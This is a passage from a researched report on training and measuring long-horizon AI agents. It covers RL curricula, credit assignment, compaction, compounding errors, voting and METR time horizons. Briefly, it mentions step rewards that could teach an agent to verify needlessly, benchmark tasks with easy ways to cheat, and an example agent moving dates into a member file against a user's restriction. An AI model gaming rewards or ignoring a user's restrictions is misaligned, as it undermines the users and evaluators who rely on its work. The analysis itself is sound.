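To avoid starting from a 1% success rate, developers usually train the model on some successful runs first. *OpenWebRL* (2026) uses a small set of runs by a stronger open model. *AutoGLM* (2024) reports that a nine-billion-parameter model completed 22.4% of a set of web tasks after training on about 1,000 demonstrations. At that rate, about 87% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success if all tasks were equally hard, compared with 8% at a rate of 1%.

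After that, even a simple method can work. WebGym kept only the successful attempts and trained the model to repeat them, which raised its success rate on test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%.

A curriculum keeps tasks at a useful difficulty as the model improves. *WebRL*, presented in 2025, builds one from the model's own failures. According to *AutoGLM*, which describes the same method, the system rewrites the instructions of failed tasks into simpler or more complicated ones. A critic filters the new instructions, and the model attempts the remaining ones in the next round. Generating tasks this way also helps when training tasks are scarce, but the model's behaviour can drift as the mix of tasks changes.

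Another kind of curriculum starts near the end of the task. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) traces the idea to robot control, where researchers started practice from states close to the goal, and applies it to language-model agents. If the club's plan had four items and the model completed each half the time, it would finish the whole plan in about 6% of attempts, but it would finish in half of them if someone had already done the first three items. Once the model can do the last item reliably, training can start one item earlier. But a prepared starting point is probably tidier than the state an agent would leave for itself, so the model still has to practise the whole task eventually.

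Some developers remove the tasks that are too hard. *AREX* (2026), a research agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, learned from questions that its developers had built backwards from known answers. They discarded questions that a shallow search could answer and those that remained unsolved after extensive attempts. Discarding the unsolved questions saves computing time, but it leaves little in the training set that existing models cannot solve.

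### Credit for part of the work

Scoring each step would give the model more to learn from than scoring only the final result. In the best-known demonstration, which used mathematics problems, a scoring model trained on judgements of each step clearly outperformed one trained on final answers. But those judgements required 800,000 human labels, and Chen and colleagues argue that no one could afford that for every kind of agent task. Most recent methods therefore try to calculate automatically how much each step contributed to the result.

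AREX's questions have answers that must meet several conditions at once. While it works, the agent checks its provisional answer against each condition and then searches for whatever is still unsettled. These checks guide the search and are not separate rewards. In reinforcement learning, the main signal is still whether the final answer is correct, with a small bonus for certain steps:

advantage of a step = advantage of the whole attempt + bonus, if it is a key step in a successful attempt

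Key steps include the first tool call that finds relevant evidence after a fruitless search, and the first step that drops a wrong candidate for a better one. The developers had found that the model was still unusually bad at predicting such steps after training on complete successful runs. The bonus is limited to successful attempts so that the model does not receive it for activity that leads nowhere. As a result, a good step in a failed attempt, like the club's date fix, still receives no credit of its own.

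On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the larger AREX model scored 82.5%, compared with 63.8% for the Qwen model it was built from. The gain also reflects other training, some of it on runs by stronger models, and a new harness, so it is weak evidence of the bonus's effect.

GraphHCA estimates how much each step changed the chance of success by dividing the chance after the step by the chance before it. A step that raises the chance from 20% to 40% has a ratio of 2, and one that lowers it from 20% to 10% has a ratio of 0.5. In principle, this ratio can distinguish the date fix from the damaging change to the file, but only if the estimates are good. The estimates come from the model's own attempts, which are scarce on long tasks.

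*Self-Credit* (2026) uses compaction for the same purpose. When the model summarises its work, it cites the earlier steps that mattered most. Training then compares the cited steps in successful and failed attempts at the same task, and gives more weight to those associated with success. The method beat the strongest rival training methods on search and research tasks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty at each step to decide how much to rely on comparing individual steps rather than whole attempts. The method was tested on simulated household and shopping tasks, with models of at most seven billion parameters.

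Rewards for steps can go wrong in the same way as final checks. Meng objects that most of these rewards depend on whether a step looks like searching or verifying, not on an estimate of whether it contributed to success. An agent trained that way could learn to verify often even when it helps little.

### Training across compactions

A model can also learn to write the summaries used in compaction and to work from them. Salle and colleagues found little difference between compaction methods with frontier models, but summaries can matter a good deal for smaller models. When Li, Hou and colleagues used GLM-4.7-Flash for the work and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate on their SWE-bench sample ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

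One training method includes compaction in the practice attempts and rewards or discourages the summary like any other action. This makes it harder to assign credit, because training handles the stretches between compactions separately. If the final score were simply placed at the end of every stretch, an action from the first stretch would seem much closer to the result than it was. The method corrects for this by reducing the advantage, which sets how strongly an action is reinforced or discouraged, according to how much the model wrote in later stretches. GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% with this correction and 63.0% without it.

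Ordinary reinforcement learning, without compaction, raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3% to 52.5%. With compaction turned on for the test, the trained model's score fell to 48.2%, below the untrained model's 50.5% with compaction. Training with compaction raised the score to 56.0%. The larger GLM-4.5-Air did benefit from combining ordinary training with compaction at test time, scoring 62.5%, more than with either alone, but it scored higher still when trained with compaction.

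The model's summaries became longer and more detailed during training when they counted towards the update, and shorter when they didn't.

Jiang and colleagues add a direct score for the summary, based on the idea that an agent should behave after compaction as it would have with the full history. The agent continues from the summary as usual. The same model, given the full history instead, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token the agent wrote. The gap between the two sets of probabilities counts against the summary. It also provides a signal for each token of the later actions:

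signal = log (probability with full history / probability with summary)

In the club's case, suppose the model has a 0.40 probability of moving the dates into the member file after reading the summary, but only a 0.05 probability with the restriction still in view. If we treat that choice as a single token, the signal is about −2.1. Training would discourage both the move and the summary that left out the restriction. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method scored 4.6 percentage points higher on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark, and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than with training on task results alone. These gains are in task success, so they don't show how many of a user's instructions the summaries kept.

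Both studies allowed at most three compactions per attempt. For GLM-4.5-Air, this meant up to four windows of 80,000 tokens, or 320,000 in total. The 25-hour Codex run processed about 13 million tokens, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Li, Hou and colleagues say that developers also used their method to train GLM-5.2, a much larger model, but their measurements cover only the two smaller models.

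### Simulated environments

Some tasks are slow because the agent has to wait for other people, such as a customer who replies the next day. In training, a simulation can produce the reply immediately, so the task takes only as long as the agent's own work. Simulation also lets many copies of the agent practise at once without bothering real customers.

*Corecraft* simulates a customer-support business, with tasks and scoring criteria written by experts. After one pass through the training tasks, the model GLM 4.6 completed 36.76% of tasks it had not seen before, up from 25.37%. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 33.49% of the same tasks.

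A simulation removes the waiting, but the agent still has to take thousands of steps, so a programming task that keeps it busy for ten hours still takes about ten hours. The agent also learns only from the consequences that the simulation's designers included. For example, if simulated customers never leave because of a rude reply, the agent has no reason to learn politeness.

### Does the training carry over?

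Almost all of this training uses tasks with quick, checkable results. Researchers disagree about how much it helps with tasks whose results are neither quick nor checkable, which include much of the work that takes people months.

The optimistic view is that this training teaches general habits, such as keeping track of what remains, checking a result before relying on it and giving up an approach that has failed. These should help with writing a business plan as well as repairing software. Corecraft offers some evidence for this, because the model trained on customer support also improved on two outside benchmarks, by 4.5% on one that tests tool calls and 7.4% on one set in a simulated shop. But both benchmarks have checkable results, and the second is close to the training task.

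Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* that training on rule-based checks does not extend naturally to fields such as law, healthcare, business and economics, where answers often can't be checked with a simple rule. A common workaround is to use another language model as the judge, but they say this creates other problems.

There is also evidence that the gains from training can be narrow even within checkable work. GLM-4.7-Flash lost most of its gain from training when only the handling of its context changed. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which reinforcement learning for search made a model worse at following instructions. These results don't rule out broad transfer, especially since the larger GLM model performed well after the same change in context handling, but they show that a higher score on the training task can hide a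 loss elsewhere.

None of these results comes from a direct test of whether training on quick, checkable tasks improves a model's performance on slow work. Researchers would need to train one copy of a model on quick, checkable tasks, leave a second copy without that training, and give both copies slow work. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. Until someone does this at scale, the evidence supports transfer between similar checkable tasks, but it doesn't establish whether the training transfers to other kinds of work.

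Some developers are trying to train on judgement directly instead of relying on transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) proposes using records of real use, simulators and hindsight judgements for work whose quality people can recognise but can't fully capture in a scoring rule. Hindsight suits slow tasks because the judge can see the consequences, but waiting for them delays training.

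The companies with the most capable agents could probably answer more of these questions than they do. They publish accounts of their harnesses and of successful long runs, but they generally don't disclose which tasks they train on, how long a training attempt lasts, how many attempts they run or how much of the scoring relies on human judgement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey under-represents unpublished industrial work. The open studies mostly use small models and attempts of at most a few hundred steps, partly because of the cost, so they show which methods can work but not how far the leading laboratories have taken them.

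## How errors add up over many steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still fail most long tasks, because later steps depend on earlier ones. In the simplest model, each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 99%, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

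Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task the agent completes at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but the agent makes a tenth as many errors, so it gets about ten times as far before the first one. Each row of the table gains less accuracy than the last, while the length grows tenfold. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that single-step tests can make progress look slower than it is.

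The last column shows how requiring high reliability shortens the tasks an agent can take on. With one error per thousand steps, an agent that must succeed 99% of the time can only take on tasks of up to ten steps.

### Repairing errors

Agents notice some of their errors. If an agent with p = 99% catches and repairs 90% of them, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step. The 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. Repairing 99% of errors would raise it to 6,931.

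This calculation assumes that the agent repairs an error before building on it, and that the repair causes no new error. It also treats all errors as equally easy to find. In the sports club example, running the same tests twice as often would not have revealed the damage to the treasurer's spreadsheet.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines how repair goes wrong in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible after a median gap of another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the faulty information. A language model annotated the runs. The sample excludes runs in which the agents repaired their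 errors and succeeded, so the study can't supply a repair rate for the formula.

### Outvoting errors

Another approach is to attempt each step three times and take the answer that at least two attempts agree on. If the attempts are independent and each is right 99% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability of at most

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The 50% length is then about 2,300 steps, for three times the computing cost.

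Most of the gain from voting depends on the attempts making their errors independently. Suppose that each attempt still errs on 1% of steps, but on one step in a thousand all three make the same mistake. The 50% length falls to about 560 steps. Adding more voters can't raise it above 693, because the vote still goes wrong on one step in a thousand. Attempts that share a model, a prompt and a set of notes have many opportunities to make the same mistake. In the club's case, three agents working from the summary that omitted the restriction might all have moved the dates into the member file.

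### Do agents have a half-life?

Steps vary in size, so counting them is a crude way to compare tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) replaces them with human time. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of fatal error in every minute of work as a person would measure it. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

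success = 2^(−task length / half-life)

The half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

The model also predicts how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work, it has about a 51% chance of completing all three, so the 80% horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% horizon. The exact ratio is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32. For 99% success, the horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

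Ord tested the ratio on METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, giving a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25.

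Claude Opus 4.5 is much further from the prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates of its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.09. With a constant hazard rate, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of 84 minutes. The 50% estimate is uncertain, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to limited data. Some other recent models are closer to the prediction. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's data that imply ratios of about 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, both released earlier in 2025.

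A low ratio means that the agent fails on some short tasks but succeeds on more long tasks than those failures would suggest. One explanation is that the hazard falls during a task. An agent that has understood the problem and got the software running may have passed the part where it was most likely to fail.

Uneven difficulty can produce the same pattern without any such change. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the harder 40%, with a constant hazard within every task. Across the whole set, its 80% horizon is about 28 minutes and its 50% horizon about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. The harder tasks cause most of the early failures, and the longer successes come almost entirely from the easier ones. Ord had acknowledged this possibility in a footnote.

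### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

success = exp(−(task length / scale)^k)

The hazard, which is the risk of failing at each moment given no failure so far, is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about 0.15 times its 50% time horizon, which still doesn't explain the ratio for Opus 4.5. Ord had expected that model's k to be closer to the human value and was puzzled when it wasn't.

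Zhao objects that this reading confuses differences between tasks with changes within them. A curve of the type METR fits, with a ratio below a quarter, could come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise during each task. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is happening, but repeated attempts at the same tasks might.

If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so one two-hour success should be more likely than two one-hour successes. If the hazard rises, it should be less likely.

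No model in METR's data had a 95% interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the intervals for all five frontier models lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. Results from the newer release were less clear. Results for three of five frontier models pointed to a rising hazard when Zhao used only runs from separate batches, but none of ten did when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

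The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. Even if both hold, longer tasks may be harder for agents than the time humans take suggests, which would look like a rising hazard. So the falling hazard that Ord inferred remains unproven, and checking it would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

The choice of curve matters most when the work demands high reliability. According to Ord, the curve with k gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve, and the data can't show which curve is right.

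### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment in which each step is almost trivial. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from mistakes in carrying out the instructions.

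Nearly all the models got the first addition right, but by turn 15 even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the simplest account of how errors add up treats it as constant.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that the history contained either no errors or a chosen share of them, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was a cause. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfectly accurate with an error-free history, but even they did worse as the share of errors rose. A model learns in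 training to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

However, the newer Qwen3 thinking models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, remained about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning directs such models towards getting the task right, and because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the record. Giving ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, because the checks used up context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

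A second test measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six. Among thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every addition has the same, independent chance of error, these lengths imply about one error per 540 additions for Gemini and one per 9,800 for GPT-5. That is 99.8% and 99.99% accuracy per step, a difference that a test of single additions would hardly show.

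The task is artificial, and success on it doesn't guarantee success on real work. The researchers also read existing records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this spiral of errors. The estimate is rough because it is often hard to tell which step of a realistic task was wrong.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent errors from accumulating at all. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempt the whole puzzle in one go usually fail beyond five or six disks.

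The researchers assigned each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned a move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the new position to the next call.

If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins by a lead of k votes with probability

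1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the error rate of the short replies, the system would get through all the moves about 35% of the time with a required lead of two votes, and about 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only slightly more than ten times as much compute. But if each agent makes many moves before a vote, the compute needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote, because long answers rarely match exactly.

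The system solved the puzzle without a single wrong move. The formula alone doesn't explain this, because some errors were shared between votes. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time. The researchers therefore set a limit of 750 tokens and discarded badly formatted replies, which reduced the number of shared errors. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

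Voting helped much less in the addition experiment, where Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains for Gemma3 12B. It favours whatever answer a model gives most often, so it can't help on steps where that answer is wrong. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. People had already supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and each position has one expected answer, so a program can compare answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. Getting agents to find the strategy and steps themselves is harder, and they mostly leave that to future work.

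### Longer runs and inconsistent failures

Voting also depends on whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task at least 30 times in most tests and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an agent's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. When an agent attempts the same software repair several times, its error is mostly bias if it breaks the same test every time and mostly variance if it breaks a different test each time. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

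The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were still clearly less consistent, although they scored about as well on average.

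Even then, length may not be the cause, because confusion may make an agent take more steps. As models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. None of the models tested is among the strongest of 2026.

Combining several attempts removes inconsistent errors more easily than consistent ones, and Hägele and colleagues found that the errors that remained were more consistent. This method works for an answer or a draft repair, but it is less useful once an agent has done something it can't undo.

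### Does compounding error rule out long autonomy?

Some critics take the simplest model of how errors add up as proof that language models can never work alone for long. The best-known version of this argument is a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed in a 2023 debate. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far. Sinha and colleagues note that the argument depends on accuracy per step staying constant and on the model never correcting itself.

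If both hold, the chance of success shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer, but this doesn't set a maximum length. An agent that takes one step a minute for 30 days takes 43,200 steps. To finish half the time, it can make at most about one lasting error per 62,000 steps on average. At p = 99%, that means repairing about 99.8% of its errors. This is demanding, but the formula doesn't show that the rate of lasting errors can't fall that low.

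In this model, a single error is also enough to make the task fail. Many tasks can succeed despite a clumsy paragraph or an unnecessary search, so an agent can make many errors and still finish. But errors can do more harm than the model implies, because they may make later errors more likely or affect every attempt in the same way.

The replies to the argument are most convincing where steps are small and mistakes are easy to recognise. They are weaker for decisions such as which customers to pursue or how to organise a large program, where a second attempt may repeat the first one's mistake and months can pass before anyone notices. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

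## Measuring agents by the time a task takes a person

No theory predicts how long a task an agent can complete, so researchers have to find out by testing. The best-known test grades tasks by how long they take a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the test, gives two reasons for this choice. The time experts needed for a task predicted well whether a model would succeed at it. Agents also seemed to have the skills for most single steps but to have trouble stringing many of them together, which longer tasks require.

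The resulting chart has spread beyond specialists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting it, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Whether the chart can support that claim depends on how METR arrives at each point.

### From tasks to a time horizon

METR describes a procedure with five steps.

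1. Collecting tasks. METR takes them from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and adds a set of short software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result.
2. Timing people. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people took 2, 3 and 9 hours, it would be the cube root of 2 × 3 × 9, or about 3.8 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.
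3. Running the agent. METR's staff choose a harness using a small practice set of tasks. They then start six independent runs on each task in a larger set, with limits on tokens and time.
4. Fitting a curve. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that here falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. The curve relates success to the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.
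5. Reading off the horizons. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore learns much more from knowing which kinds of task GPT-5 can do than from knowing only how long a task takes.

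### The curve and a worked example

The logistic curve has this formula:

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, success is 50% for any value of β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate s:

horizon at s = h × ((1 − s) / s)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. For the curve to pass through both points, (3.1 / 16)^β has to equal 0.25, so β is about 0.845. Doubling the task's length then multiplies the ratio of failures to successes by 2^0.845, or about 1.8. That ratio is 1 to 1 on a 16-hour task. It is about 2.2 to 1 on a 40-hour task, which is about a 32% chance of success, and about 59 to 1 on a task of 2,000 hours (roughly a working year), which is about a 1.7% chance.

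Starting from the same 50% horizon, the constant hazard rate that Ord first proposed gives very different estimates. The table also includes the more flexible curve he later adopted, in which the hazard can fall during a task. That curve passes through both of the agent's horizons if k is about 0.69.

| Human time of the task | Logistic curve | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
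| 3.1 hours | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 18% | 27% |
| 2,000 hours | 1.7% | practically zero | about 1 in 280 million |

The constant-hazard curve misses the 80% horizon, which counts against it for this agent. The other two curves agree exactly at both horizons and differ by only five percentage points at 40 hours. But at 2,000 hours, about a working year, one gives a chance of success millions of times greater than the other. Someone who ran a hundred such agents on tasks of that length would expect one or two successes under the higher curve and none under the lower.

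Testing on somewhat longer tasks would not easily settle which curve is right. Telling 32% from 27% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 independent runs, and six runs on the same task are not independent. Small changes in the inputs can also change the estimate a lot. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. Using 4 hours instead of 3.1 in the example makes β exactly 1 and lowers the chance of completing the year-long task from 1.7% to 0.8%. Estimates for year-long tasks based on measurements of hours-long tasks therefore depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

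The logistic curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve in place of the straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. The flexible version was also more accurate at predicting results it had not been fitted to. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

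This correction makes the progress of recent AI models look more impressive. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, mostly within the range where difficulty hardly changes. It then grew 18-fold in the 14 months to Claude Opus 4.6, entirely beyond that range.

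### Three versions of the test

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first version of the test eventually covered 170 tasks and 33 models.

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these five:

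| Model | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |

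The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, which show how much the estimate might change with a different set of tasks. METR calculates them by drawing many random samples from its task groups, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve to each sample. Because all the models face largely the same tasks, two models can differ clearly in ability even if their intervals overlap.

The new tasks changed the trend as well as the individual values. The models themselves had not changed, but older ones came out weaker and newer ones stronger, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024 alone, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. Comparisons of doubling times therefore need to account for the tasks and years they cover.

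METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. GPT-4o and o3 did slightly better under the old system, but on the new set of tasks, three models had almost the same horizons under both systems. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January values in the table are not final.

The third version followed on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented METR's new evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker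 at tasks that call for judgement than at programming.

### Too few long tasks

To find the limit of what an agent can do, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, counts 19 software tasks in the set that were estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. With so few failures among the longest tasks, the data could fit a horizon of 15 hours or 50. Lee reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66, and quotes David Rein of METR, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

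When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore could not reliably measure how far beyond 16 hours a model could go.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, and it has worked before. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate in the first version and 2.3 times in Time Horizon 1.1. But long tasks are expensive to time. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and relied on estimates for the others. Having three people attempt one 2,000-hour task would take three working years of labor, and more if anyone gave up and had to be replaced. As the test extends to longer work, its human times will increasingly come from people's estimates rather than timed attempts.

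Even poor estimates of task length may distort the results less than one would expect. If experts consistently thought long tasks would take twice as long as they do, the measured horizons of the strongest agents would be up to twice too high. At a doubling time of about four months, the chart would show agents reaching a given horizon up to about four months too early. An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would change the trend itself.

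### Is 50% too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview mainly because METR's graph requires only 50% success, and few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. He argues that unreliability has been the key problem with generative AI and that a graph with this threshold doesn't address it. He also dismisses the worry that the model had outgrown the test, since there would be plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks if METR required 80% or 95% success.

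An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. In the worked example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about 29 minutes on the logistic curve, and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. The shorter figures are more relevant to someone who needs an agent to work unsupervised and can't easily check the result.

METR replies that it can't measure the 99% horizon accurately with its current tasks. It would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

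METR also says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and expects the same at higher success rates. This is plausible because, as long as β stays the same, the formula makes the horizon at every success rate a fixed multiple of the 50% horizon, so all of them double at the same pace. A higher required success rate then makes the horizon much shorter, and an agent improving at that pace would reach any given task length later at 80% than at 50%.

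β does not always stay the same, though, as the unusually low 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 shows. Part of the reason may be the curve itself. It has only two adjustable numbers, so METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately from the 50% one. When an agent unexpectedly solves a few very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent has improved. So Marcus is right that an 80% horizon of three or four hours lies well within the range of METR's tasks, but the missing long tasks still affect the estimate.

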